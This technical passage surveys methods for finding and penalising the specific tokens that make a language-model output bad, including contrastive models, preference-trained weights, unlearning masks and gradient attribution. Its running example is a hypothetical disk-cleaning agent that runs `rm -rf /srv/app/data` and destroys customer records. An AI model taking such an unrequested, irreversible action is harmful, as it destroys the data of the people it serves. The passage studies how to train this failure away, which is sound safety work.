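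Combining the two methods gives a tighter bound. The danger before a token is at least the token's probability times the danger after it. If 10 of 64 rollouts after "biggest" are dangerous, the danger before it is at least about 0.0005 × 10/64, or 0.000078. This estimate includes the runs that delete `uploads`, and it is much closer to the true 0.0001 than either the recorded ending or a count of zero. It still leaves out every plan that doesn't contain "biggest", and the developers can add those plans only after someone finds an example of each.

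The probability of one fixed ending is also a poor guide to which token matters, because it rises at every unlikely token, whether or not the token is dangerous. Suppose the recorded command spells the options as `-r -f`, which the agent does 1% of the time. The probability of the recorded ending jumps a hundredfold at that spelling, although the danger stays the same. The spelling is just as unusual when the agent deletes the cache, so comparing with the token's probability in safe runs would cancel out the jump.

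## Comparing a model of failures with a model of successes

The spelling `-r -f` seemed to matter in the recorded run only because the agent rarely uses it. Developers can cancel out the effect of such habits by training one copy of the model on runs that ended well and another on runs that ended badly. They then run the recorded call through both copies and compare the probabilities for each token. This comparison gives a contrastive likelihood score, which takes one pass through each copy and needs no rollouts or sandbox.

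Suppose for a moment that the copies are perfect: the first gives exactly the probabilities that hold among the agent's safe runs, and the second those that hold among its dangerous runs. If $p_t$ is the policy's own probability for a token, and $V_{t-1}$ and $V_t$ are the danger before and after it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{\text{bad}} = p_t\,\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}, \qquad P_{\text{good}} = p_t\,\frac{1-V_t}{1-V_{t-1}}$$

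Dividing one by the other removes $p_t$:

$$\frac{P_{\text{bad}}}{P_{\text{good}}} = \frac{V_t/(1-V_t)}{V_{t-1}/(1-V_{t-1})}$$

This is the factor by which the token multiplies the odds of a disaster. In the recorded run, "biggest" raises the danger from 0.0001 to 0.16, which multiplies the odds by about 1,900. `rm` raises it from 0.16 to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by 21. The unusual spelling has a factor of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. Perfect copies would therefore supply the ratios that 64 rollouts can't estimate when the danger is small, but trained copies only approximate them.

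### The score in cDPO

Lin and colleagues, who found critical tokens in math answers with rollouts, used a comparison of this kind to choose tokens for training. Their method, cDPO, starts with 64 sampled answers to each problem. The good model learns from one correct answer per problem. The bad model learns from the most common wrong answers, enough of them to account for half of the failed attempts. Each token of a wrong answer then gets the score

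$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P_{\text{good}} - \beta\log P_{\text{bad}} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the scores of all possible tokens at that position sum to one, and $\beta$ was 1 in the experiments. A low $s_t$ means that the token is more typical of wrong answers. In the DPO loss, the method multiplies each token's term in the wrong answer by $1-s_t$ and leaves the correct answer unweighted.

After the disk-cleaning agent writes `/srv/app/`, the candidates for the next token are `cache`, `data` and `uploads`. With $\beta = 1$, each score is proportional to $P_{\text{good}}^2/P_{\text{bad}}$. The last column shows the weight each token would get if it appeared in the bad call. The bottom two rows come from other positions, where the two models agree.

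| Token | Good model | Bad model | Score $s_t$ | Weight $1-s_t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `cache` | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| `data` | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| `uploads` | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Rare spelling of the options | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The formula weights the three paths correctly and gives the quotation mark almost no weight. But it gives the harmless spelling almost the same weight as the path that destroys the records. The formula has $1+\beta$ copies of $\log P_{\text{good}}$ and only $\beta$ copies of $\log P_{\text{bad}}$, so when the two models agree, one copy doesn't cancel. The score then depends only on the token's probability, and every rare token looks critical. The plain ratio $P_{\text{bad}}/P_{\text{good}}$ doesn't have this flaw.

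Both models also condition on everything the agent has already written, which matters when the plan contains the mistake. After "I will clear the biggest directory, which is data", a perfect good model would still rule out `data`, because no safe run contains that deletion. A trained good model has had few safe runs with such a plan to learn from, so it will probably follow the plan. If it gives `data` 0.95 and `cache` 0.04, and the bad model gives them 0.98 and 0.01, the weight on `data` falls to about 0.16. The weight is then high at "biggest" and low at the harm-determining token, so developers who want to penalise the argument itself need to score the call without the plan or use another method.

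### What the training results show

Lin and colleagues trained three models on two sets of math problems. RPO, the strongest alternative, is DPO with an added term that raises the likelihood of the correct answer.

| Training | GSM8K, average % correct | MATH500, average % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO, better of two starting points | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
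| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

cDPO came first for every model on both tests, but the margins over RPO were uneven. On GSM8K, the lead was 4.0 points for DeepSeek-math-7B, 1.1 for Llama-3-70B and 0.4 for Llama-3-8B. On MATH500, DeepSeek's lead was 0.2 points, which is a single problem out of 500.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right tokens. Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO, because weights below 1 shrink the loss. The weights also change the balance between the two answers. The log-probability of each token in a shared opening such as `rm -rf /srv/app/` cancels in DPO, but in cDPO it has a coefficient of 1 in the good answer and $1-s_t$ in the bad one, which leaves $s_t$. Training therefore makes the shared opening more likely, somewhat as RPO's extra term does. The log-probability of correct answers rose under cDPO and RPO, and fell under DPO.

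Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each answer would separate these effects, because it keeps the same weights but breaks their connection to particular tokens. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), which studies a related method, uses this control, but Lin and colleagues don't report a similar one. They also don't report how often the lowest scores fell on the critical tokens that they had already identified, using rollouts, in about 200 wrong answers. That comparison would have required no new rollouts.

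### Recounting the cost

Lin and colleagues counted passes through the model to calculate that their method took 0.002% as much computation as rollouts. Rollouts needed 581,425 extra tokens per answer, at one pass per token, or about 4.4 billion passes for 7,500 answers. The two models needed 78,393 passes for training and 15,000 for scoring.

These passes aren't comparable, because a pass in a rollout produces one token, while a pass in training or scoring processes a whole answer. Setting the paper's rollout formula, $64\,T^2/2$, equal to 581,425 gives a typical answer length of about 135 tokens. The 93,393 passes therefore process about 12.6 million tokens, or 0.3% of the rollouts' total.

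The count also excludes the 64 answers per problem that the two models learn from. Sampling these answers for 7,500 problems, at 135 tokens each, takes another 65 million tokens and brings the total to 1.8%. Developers who need the answers anyway to make preference pairs can ignore these extra tokens.

| What the count includes | Share of the cost of rollouts |
| --- | --- |
| Passes through the model | 0.002% |
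| Tokens processed in training and scoring | 0.3% |
| The same, plus sampling 64 answers per problem | 1.8% |

If we count everything, rollouts take about 56 times as much compute as the contrast, not 47,000 times. The saving is still large and grows with the length of the text.

### Weights from preference-trained models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, used the plain ratio and so avoided the leftover factor. For a token in the rejected answer, the weight is

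$$w_t = \exp\left(-\text{clamp}\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{good}}}{P_{\text{bad}}},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

where the clamp replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. For the preferred answer, the minus sign in front of the clamp disappears. In the server example, the log-ratio for `data` is −2.3, which the clamp raises to −0.5, so the weight is 1.65. The rare spelling and the quotation mark both get 1. The ranking is right, but the most dangerous token can never get more than 1.65 times the weight of a neutral one. In a 40-token call, nearly all of the penalty would still fall on the other 39 tokens.

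They built the two models in three ways and measured how often the final model's answers to harmful requests were safe, with the classifier Llama Guard as the judge. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B trained on two preference datasets:

| Source of the token weights | PKU-SafeRLHF, % safe | Anthropic-HH, % safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary DPO) | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| One model told to be harmless or harmful | 75.9 | 55.9 |
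| Fine-tuning on preferred or rejected answers | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| DPO with the preferences in normal or reversed order | 96.7 | 92.6 |

Reversed DPO trains the bad model to prefer the rejected answers. It probably works best because fine-tuning on two similar sets of answers teaches both copies of the model mostly the same things, while DPO trains on the difference between the two sets.

Setting all the weights to 1 lowered the 96.7% to 74.9%, so the weights matter. Random weights lowered it to 21%, but this control is less useful than it seems because Liu and colleagues drew the weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights were negative, and a negative weight reverses the loss on its token.

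Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, turned such scores into a hard mask. Their method, SePO, scores each token by comparing a DPO-trained model with the same model before DPO. It then trains another model only on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred answer and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. On Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions, this raised the win rate of LLaMA2-Chat-13B from 12.0% to 15.5%. The best method that trained on all tokens reached 14.7%.

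The oracle can be much smaller than the model that learns from its scores. One with 410 million parameters chose useful tokens for a model with 6.9 billion. But the oracle needs a lot of training data. Yang and colleagues trained oracles on progressively smaller portions of a dataset of 61,135 preference pairs. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B, the selection began to do harm when the oracle had seen less than about 70% of the pairs, or 43,000. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 40%.

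Selecting a fixed share of tokens also works badly for tool calls. Thirty per cent of a 40-token call is 12 tokens, so the selection includes at least 11 harmless tokens along with `data`. With TinyLLaMA, raising the penalised share of each rejected answer from 10% to as much as 90% made the trained model worse in four of five settings. SePO was also less reliable in math and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the logic of a solution.

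### One model under two prompts

Using two prompts is the easiest way to get a contrast, since the developers don't have to train anything. They can ask the agent to read the same call once as a careful administrator and once as a careless one. Liu and colleagues saw little benefit from their prompt-based version, which they attribute to the mismatch between the dataset's answers and what the model itself would write. With answers the model had written, prompt-based weights raised the share of safe answers from 49.8% with DPO to 68.3%. Weights from DPO-trained pairs of models still did better, at 81.3%.

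In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) examined what the prompts change by having the model read 400 answers to math questions. It read each answer once with a hint that the solution was correct and brilliant, and once with a hint that it was wrong and terrible. For every token, they measured how far each hint moved the log-probability from its value without a hint.

If the shifts carried information about correctness, praise and criticism should move many tokens in opposite directions. Of the 8% to 10% of tokens that moved noticeably under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The largest shifts fell on words such as "The", "But", "So" and "Therefore". "The" became noticeably more likely 8,328 times after praise and 13,979 times after criticism. Digits and mathematical operators, which make up the calculation, hardly moved. Three milder pairs of hints, including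 one that gave a correct or an incorrect reference solution, led to the same conclusion.

For training, He, Wu and Wang started with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives every token in an answer equal credit. They then used the direction of the shift to decide whether to reward or penalise the tokens that shifted most. This reversed the credit of only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the model was repeating "the" and "but" and solving no problems.

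That experiment used a single hint, the true answer, so it doesn't rule out that contrasting two hints would work. Subtracting the shift under one hint from the shift under the other cancels whatever they have in common. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) does this for questions about images and argues that scores computed without a pair of hints can drift even when a token's real dependence on the answer stays the same. *CEPO* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen the right answer with one that has seen a wrong answer. In a geometry problem it shows, the algebra and the final answer get the strongest weights and filler words stay near neutral, though one problem is weak evidence.

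He, Wu and Wang also tested an existing method that contrasts correct and incorrect answers. It beat GRPO in eight of ten combinations of model and benchmark, but never by more than 1.3 points. Their own method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation, gives less credit, rather than more, to tokens that react strongly to the hints. With reductions of at most 20%, it beat every other method in all ten combinations. Reductions of up to 50% or 100% made training collapse, because the model still needs words such as "The" and "But" to write coherent text.

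A small misplacement may not matter much in long answers. When *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* averaged contrastive scores over windows of ten tokens, the model learned a puzzle task only slightly more slowly. But in a tool call, ten tokens can cover the whole path and its surrounding punctuation. Before using prompts to mask tool calls, developers should check that the difference between the two readings is larger at `data` than at "I" or "will".

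### Unlearning as a test with a negative loss

The methods described so far mostly change preferences. Unlearning is closer to penalising a catastrophic call. It trains a model to stop producing particular text, such as private facts or copyrighted articles, while keeping the rest of its abilities. The basic method minimises $\log p$ on every token of the text to forget, and usually adds ordinary training on text the model should retain.

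*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) chooses which tokens to unlearn by comparing two assistant models, one trained on all the data and the other only on the data to keep. Its method, Selective Unlearning, marks a token if the two models' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold, usually 0.8 or 0.9. It also marks the two tokens on each side so that the whole phrase is unlearned.

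On a collection of BBC news articles, the original model scored 0.55 on questions about articles it should remember. After the same unlearning, it scored 0.17 without the mask and 0.19 or 0.20 with it. The mask helped, but the model still lost most of the knowledge it should have kept. Unlearning removed the targeted knowledge about equally well with and without the mask. The assistants can be very simple, since 20-megabyte tables of short word sequences did about as well as two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models.

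Neither the threshold nor the window suits a tool call. The two models in the server example give `data` probabilities of 0.60 and 0.06, a difference of 0.54, so the method wouldn't mark it. A token that is a thousand times as likely in dangerous runs, but still rare, would never pass the threshold. If the method did mark `data`, the window would also include the closing quotation mark. Some of the unlearned models answered questions about forgotten text with a string of S's or with "said said said". An agent that does this in a tool call will fail to free any disk space, though it will leave the records intact.

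*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label the words a model should forget. With an unlearning loss on every word, the model's general usefulness score fell from 0.76 to 0.11. With the loss only on the labelled words, usefulness still fell by 74%. The model also forgot words the loss wasn't applied to, because all tokens share the same weights.

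Adding an ordinary training loss on the unlabelled words slowed the decline considerably. A second change penalised the logit of the unwanted word instead of its probability, since a model can also lower a probability by raising the logits of unrelated words. With both changes, the model kept about 70% of its usefulness after forgetting a tenth of the data. The first change is easy to copy for tool calls, by training normally on `rm -rf /srv/app/` and penalising only what follows.

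### Why a mask should reduce noise

*Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for masks. Each token contributes a gradient, the direction in which its loss moves the model's weights. Suppose only $k$ of $T$ tokens have gradients that remove the unwanted knowledge, and the rest push in unrelated directions. A loss on the whole text includes the signal from $k$ tokens and the noise from all $T$. A mask that keeps only the $k$ useful tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor on the order of $T/k$, which is 40 when one token in a 40-token call determines the harm.

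The argument assumes that the mask contains every useful token. If the mask leaves out `data`, there is no signal. Extra tokens also reduce the benefit. Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, keeps the top 20% of tokens, which would be eight in this call. If all tokens are about equally noisy, the benefit is a factor of about 5.

TokenUnlearn doesn't need a second model. It hides the nouns in a question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. It combines this change, weighted 0.7, with the model's uncertainty at that position, weighted 0.3. On questions about biological and computer security hazards, the mask helped the model keep general knowledge more than it helped it forget hazardous knowledge. With the NPO unlearning loss, Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 75.9% to 42.6% without the mask and to 40.8% with it. Its score on MMLU, a test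 of general knowledge, fell from 66.3% to 57.1% without the mask and to 61.6% with it.

For tool calls, though, this score is limited because it records the size of the change but not its direction. Hiding the directory listing would probably change the probability of `cache` as much as that of `data`, so the method could find the position where the agent chooses a directory but couldn't show whether it chose badly. That may be enough for developers who already know that the call was dangerous.

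### How good the scores and the losses are

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) compares several kinds of token score with labels for the words that carry the information to forget, a check that is missing from cDPO. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen labelled token above a randomly chosen unlabelled one, which is 50% for guessing.

Scores from auxiliary models, including both versions of Selective Unlearning, reached only 54% to 63%, while simply marking all the nouns reached about 67%. The paper's own method, ATWU, which learns the weights during unlearning, scored highest at 75%. A small scorer takes the model's internal state at each token as input, and training favours tokens that the model can forget without doing worse on the text to keep. A language model produced the labels, so they are an imperfect standard, but the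 two-model comparison did badly even allowing for that.

However, better scores weren't enough. Yüce and colleagues tested combinations of token weights and losses on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The net score is the percentage of target knowledge the model lost minus the percentage of other knowledge it lost.

| Token weights | Loss | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two language models (Selective Unlearning) | log p | 27.2 |
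| Two word-sequence tables (Selective Unlearning) | log p | 39.7 |
| True labels | log p | 39.5 |
| None | Saturated | 41.5 |
| True labels | Saturated | 86.2 |
| Learned (ATWU) | Saturated, adjusted for uncertain tokens | 78.1 |

The saturated loss is $p^\beta\log p$, where $\beta$ is a positive setting unrelated to the one in cDPO. Unlike $\log p$, it has a minimum, at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, so its gradient shrinks as the probability approaches that level. A perfect mask with $\log p$ scored slightly worse than the saturated loss with no mask. Combining the mask and the saturated loss more than doubled the score of either alone. These are single runs on a 1-billion-parameter model, but the differences are large.

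This loss is lowest when a token's probability is $e^{-1/\beta}$, so training *raises* the probability of a catastrophic token that is already rarer than that. With $\beta = 0.1$, that level is about 0.000045, and the loss would make a one-in-a-million deletion more likely. To avoid this, developers would have to set $\beta$ below about 0.07 or switch the loss off for tokens whose probability is already below their target.

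### Typical of failures, but harmless

Comparing the two models picks up any difference between the two sets of runs, which may include differences unrelated to harm. Suppose the dangerous runs come from an older agent that writes `-r -f`, and the safe ones from a newer agent that writes `-rf`. The spelling then distinguishes the two sets almost perfectly, and may score higher than `data`. The same happens if most of the failures come from servers that keep applications in `/srv` and most of the successes from servers that use `/opt`. The Bayes calculation holds only when both sets come from the same policy doing the same tasks. Lin and colleagues met this condition because one model wrote both the right and the wrong answers to each problem.

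Agent developers can't easily do the same. If an agent makes one destructive deletion in 10,000 runs, collecting 1,000 natural examples takes ten million runs, and SePO's oracle needed tens of thousands of pairs. The bad model therefore has to learn from catastrophes invented by a person or another model. If the safe examples are real logs, the contrast will pick up the style of the invented ones. To avoid this, the same author should write both sets, or the developers should make each dangerous example by editing a safe run.

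If the developers make edited runs by changing only the path, the bad model learns nothing about plans that lead to the wrong path, and "biggest" will look harmless. They also already know which token they changed, so they don't need to compare the models to find it, but they can use it to test the score. They can train the two models on some of the pairs and measure how often the edited token has the highest ratio in the remaining dangerous calls. If it usually does, even for tools and directories absent from training, the score could help find the dangerous token in logged calls that have no safe version to compare with.

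## Tracing a score back to tokens through gradients

Comparing two models requires many examples of failure, and direct substitution requires a new judge call for every edit. If the judge is a neural network and the developers have its weights, they can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of every edit from the original judge call alone.

A neural network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. The danger score $D$ changes continuously with these numbers, so it has a gradient with respect to each token's embedding $e_t$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_t}D$ lists the rates at which the score changes as each number in the embedding changes. If a neutral token has the embedding $e_0$, a first-order Taylor approximation gives the score after the neutral token takes position $t$:

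$$D(x_{t\leftarrow 0}) \approx D(x) + \nabla_{e_t}D^\top(e_0-e_t)$$

The estimated effect of the original token is therefore

$$E_t = D(x)-D(x_{t\leftarrow 0}) \approx \nabla_{e_t}D^\top(e_t-e_0)$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (2, 1) for `data` and (0, 1) for the neutral token, and the gradient at `data` were (0.4, −0.3). The embeddings differ by (2, 0), so the estimated effect would be 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.8. If the call's danger score were 0.9, the estimated score after replacing `data` with the neutral token would be 0.1.

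One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the tokens at once. It takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces the score. For a 40-token call, the two passes together take about as much computation as three forward passes, while testing one substitution per token takes 40.

The formula works only for a differentiable judge, so the judge can't be a sandbox or a list of protected directories. It also relies on two assumptions that often fail: that the score changes almost linearly between the two embeddings, and that the judge treats the replacement as neutral.

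### Dividing a verdict among the tokens

An early shortcut used attention weights, which a language model already computes to set how much each token draws on the others. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided a reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to the attention they received in its last layer. This takes almost no extra computation, but attention weights are never negative, so unlike gradients, they can't show whether a token raised or lowered the score.

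Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, applied gradients to the verdict of a language model. Their judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion, and writes "true" if the answer meets the criterion and "false" if it doesn't. If $z$ is the verdict, each token gets a score $b_t$ and a share $\alpha_t$:

$$b_t = \nabla_{e_t}\log p(z)^\top e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}$$

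The neutral embedding here is a vector of zeros, so $e_0$ drops out. The shares sum to one, and $\tau$ controls how unequal they are. Each token receives its share of the points the criterion is worth.

Grad2Reward computes shares only for criteria that the answer meets. If developers used it to penalize tool calls with a criterion such as "keeps the customer records", it would assign no blame when `rm -rf /srv/app/data` fails that criterion. They would have to write the criterion as "deletes customer records" and give it negative points.

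The training step also gives each token the sum of the shares from that token to the end of the answer. If `data` has the entire penalty, every token before it gets the full penalty too, and the tokens after it get none. The agent would learn to avoid `rm -rf /srv/app/` as much as `data`. To get a mask, the developers should use $\alpha_t$ directly.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Each model's judge was a frozen copy of itself from before training. Grad2Reward did better than GRPO, which spreads credit evenly, in all 24 combinations of model, question set and grader. On the medical test HealthBench, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1 with Grad2Reward and 47.8 with GRPO.

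The gradient's direction mattered. When the method used only its length, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.0 or 38.7 on HealthBench, depending on how length was measured, compared with 39.5 for GRPO and 44.5 for the full method. (The ablation table makes the length-based versions look better than they were, because its GRPO row repeats the untrained model's scores.) A gradient's length shows how sensitive the judge is at a position, but not which way the token there pushed the verdict.

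### When the judge is too confident

The shares in Grad2Reward become less informative as the judge becomes more certain. Suppose a judge computes a logit $z$ and converts it into a danger score $D = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The logit is −4 for a harmless call, and `data` raises it to 8, which gives a danger score of 0.9997. Replacing `data` would lower the score to 0.018, but the gradient is nearly zero because the sigmoid is almost flat at 8.

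| Quantity whose gradient we take | Estimated effect of `data` | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger score, D | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| Log of the danger score | 0.004 | 4.02 |
| Logit, z | 12 | 12 |

The method spreads the penalty more evenly across tokens when the danger is more obvious. With $\tau = 1$, a score of 0.004 gives `data` 2.51% of the penalty in a 40-token call whose other tokens have no effect, compared with 2.50% under an equal split. If the judge were undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for its verdict, and `data` still added 12 to the logit, its score would be 6 and its share 91%.

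Taking the gradient of the logit fixes this case. Dividing each token's estimate by their sum would also help, because the sigmoid shrinks all the estimates by the same factor. Neither works when the saturation occurs deeper in the network. Suppose the logit is

$$z = -4 + 8\min(1,x) + y$$

where $x$ measures how clearly the network recognises a protected directory. `data` contributes $x = 2$, and `-rf` contributes $y = 1$. Replacing `data` would lower the logit by 8, while replacing `-rf` would lower it by 1. But a slight change to the embedding of `data` leaves $x$ above 1, so its gradient is exactly zero. All the blame falls on `-rf`, and no rescaling can recover the right answer.

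Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from the neutral embedding to the real one. In the example, the gradient with respect to $x$ is 8 from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 2. The average is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect, 8. The drawback is that every point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass.

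### Choosing the neutral token

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, tested how much the neutral token matters. Their method, P2T, starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. If $R_s$ is the score of a step and $I_t$ is the gradient estimate of a token's effect on it, the token's reward is

$$r_t = R_s + \eta\,w_t R_s, \qquad w_t = \frac{|I_t|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

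where the sum covers the tokens in the step and $\eta$ is 0.5. Training adds this reward to the usual one for a correct final answer.

The neutral token is the padding token, which software uses to fill out short texts and which almost never appears in a solution. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this and three other choices, and measured its average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

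| Training | Average accuracy, % |
| --- | --- |
| Reward for the final answer only | 48.0 |
| Step scores, shared equally within each step | 50.6 |
| P2T with the padding token | 53.8 |
| P2T with the average embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| P2T with a vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| P2T with the marker that ends a chat turn | 50.3 |

With the wrong neutral token, the attribution was useless. According to Wu and colleagues, the end marker did poorly because it is closely connected with finishing an answer, which the reward model has learned to judge. Grad2Reward uses the vector of zeros, an input the reward model never saw in training.

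For tool calls, even padding may be a bad choice, because it breaks the path just as the filler `xxxx` did. The developers can instead set $e_0$ to the embedding of `cache`, `uploads` or any other real directory. The gradient doesn't depend on the replacement, so a single backward pass covers them all.

P2T also ignores the sign of the estimate, so in a bad step it gives the heaviest penalty to the token with the strongest influence, even if that influence was good. Suppose the agent writes `rm -ri /srv/app/data`, where `i` makes the command require confirmation before each deletion. A judge would probably give this call a lower danger score because of the `i`, and P2T would penalise the `i` for it. Wu and colleagues tried using the sign, but average accuracy fell to 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative parts within a step don't balance. A mask for dangerous calls should still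 use the sign, because its purpose is to find tokens that raise the danger.

The formula shifts surprisingly little reward between tokens, given the gain of 3.2 points. Even if one token in a 40-token step has all the influence, it gets only 1.5 times the reward of each of the others, or 3.7% of the total. The effect is even smaller in longer texts because the shares $w_t$ have to add up to one. This may explain why P2T did no better than GRPO when another group tested it on whole chat answers.

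### Where a penalty would move the policy

In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argued that a token's influence on the judge is the wrong quantity for training. A penalty shifts probability from the token to the policy's other options, rather than replacing the token with padding. Their method, DATC, estimates whether that shift would improve the reward.

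For each candidate token $b$ at a position, the reward model's gradient gives a linear estimate of its value, $v_b = \nabla_{e_t}R^\top e_b$. If $p_b$ is the policy's probability for the candidate, $\bar v$ the average value under the policy and $a$ the token that the policy wrote, the credit is

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[p_a(v_a-\bar v)-\sum_b p_b^2(v_b-\bar v)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. The formula is the inner product of the direction in logit space that raises the reward fastest and the direction that makes the written token more likely. A negative $d_t$ means lowering the token's probability should raise the reward.

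The server example shows the difference from plain attribution. In this example, `data` and `uploads` have a value of −0.9, `cache` has a value of 0, and $\sigma$ is 1. The judge rates `data` the same in every row of this table, but the credit `data` receives depends on the alternatives.

| Policy's options after `/srv/app/` | Credit for `data` |
| --- | --- |
| `data` 50%, `cache` 50% | −0.225 |
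| `data` 50%, `uploads` 30%, `cache` 20% | −0.058 |
| `data` 50%, `uploads` 50% | 0 |
| `data` 0.0001%, `cache` the rest | −0.0000018 |

When `uploads` is the only alternative, DATC correctly shows that penalizing `data` would achieve nothing. In the last row, though, a token that the policy writes once in a million times gets almost no credit, because suppressing it barely changes the average reward. The method is therefore poor at finding rare catastrophes unless the reward reflects how much worse they are than ordinary mistakes, which a danger score with a maximum of 1 can't do.

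DATC turns the credit into weights with $w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $A$ is positive for answers with above-average rewards and negative for the rest. In the main experiments, the weights stay between 0.25 and 4. These are the win rates of Qwen3-14B-Base on two tests of open-ended chat, with another language model as the judge:

| Training | AlpacaEval, % | Arena-Hard, % |
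| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each answer | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, using only the lengths of the two directions | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Shuffling the weights removes the whole improvement, so the gain comes from their placement. cDPO lacked this control. Seven human evaluators also compared answers from GRPO, P2T, DATC and a fourth method on 120 prompts, and DATC won on 65% of the prompts.

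The improvement was much smaller for a model that was already instruction-tuned. Qwen3-14B's AlpacaEval score rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, which is within the variation between training runs.

Hu and colleagues show the weights for four excerpts. In one, an answer about the Amazon rainforest wrongly lists "Tap water" as a factor that supports wildlife, and the highlighted word is "water". Rainwater does support wildlife, so the mistake was "Tap". A penalty on "water" would come one token too late, like a penalty on the second half of `userdata`.

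### Tokens that a penalty should spare

Penalising bad answers can also make good ones less likely, an effect known from preference training as likelihood displacement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that this also happens in GRPO, especially when a wrong answer is nearly right. In one example, the model has to count the odd primes below 30. It lists them correctly at first but leaves out 29 at the end. GRPO then penalises all the correct steps along with the omission.

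Their method, NTHR, uses gradients to find the tokens in a wrong answer that share the most with the correct ones. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the prediction error at position $k$, which is 1 for the token written there and 0 for all others, minus the policy's probabilities. Let $h_k$ be the vector with which the model summarises the text before that position. The score of token $k'$ in a wrong answer is

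$$s_{k'} = \sum_k (\varepsilon_k^\top\varepsilon_{k'})(h_k^\top h_{k'})$$

where $k$ runs over all the tokens in the correct answers. Each term is the inner product of the two tokens' gradients in the model's last layer. If it is positive, a small step that makes the wrong answer's token less likely does the same to the correct answer's token.

The next example compares `rm -rf /srv/app/data` with the safe `rm -rf /srv/app/cache`, both written after the same text. In this example, the agent would use `rm` 20% of the time and otherwise list the files with `ls`. The table compares tokens at the same position and leaves out terms that pair different positions.

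| Bad call | Safe call | Policy's probabilities | Product of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `rm` | `rm` | `rm` 0.2, `ls` 0.8 | +1.28 |
| `/srv` | `/srv` | `/srv` 0.99, one alternative 0.01 | +0.0002 |
| `data` | `cache` | `data` 0.5, `uploads` 0.3, `cache` 0.2 | −0.32 |

Every token in `rm -rf /srv/app/` follows the same text in the bad call and the safe one, so its error and summary vectors are identical in both. The product of a vector with itself can't be negative, and lowering the probability of `rm` in the bad call lowers it equally in the safe one. A penalty should therefore skip these shared tokens. The product for `data` is negative, so penalising `data` makes `cache` more likely.

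The score for `/srv` is tiny because the $\log p$ loss has a very small gradient for a token that is nearly certain. The unlikelihood loss has a gradient $p/(1-p)$ times as large, so anyone using it should multiply the score by that factor, which is 99 for `/srv`.

This test can also exempt the wrong token from the penalty. If the probabilities were 0.1 for `data`, 0.8 for `uploads` and 0.1 for `cache`, the product for `data` and `cache` would be +0.46. Most of the probability that `data` loses would go to `uploads`, and `cache` would become less likely. NTHR would correctly flag the penalty as harmful to the safe call, but exempting `data` would leave a destructive option unpenalized. Adding a positive loss on `cache` solves the problem and keeps the penalty.

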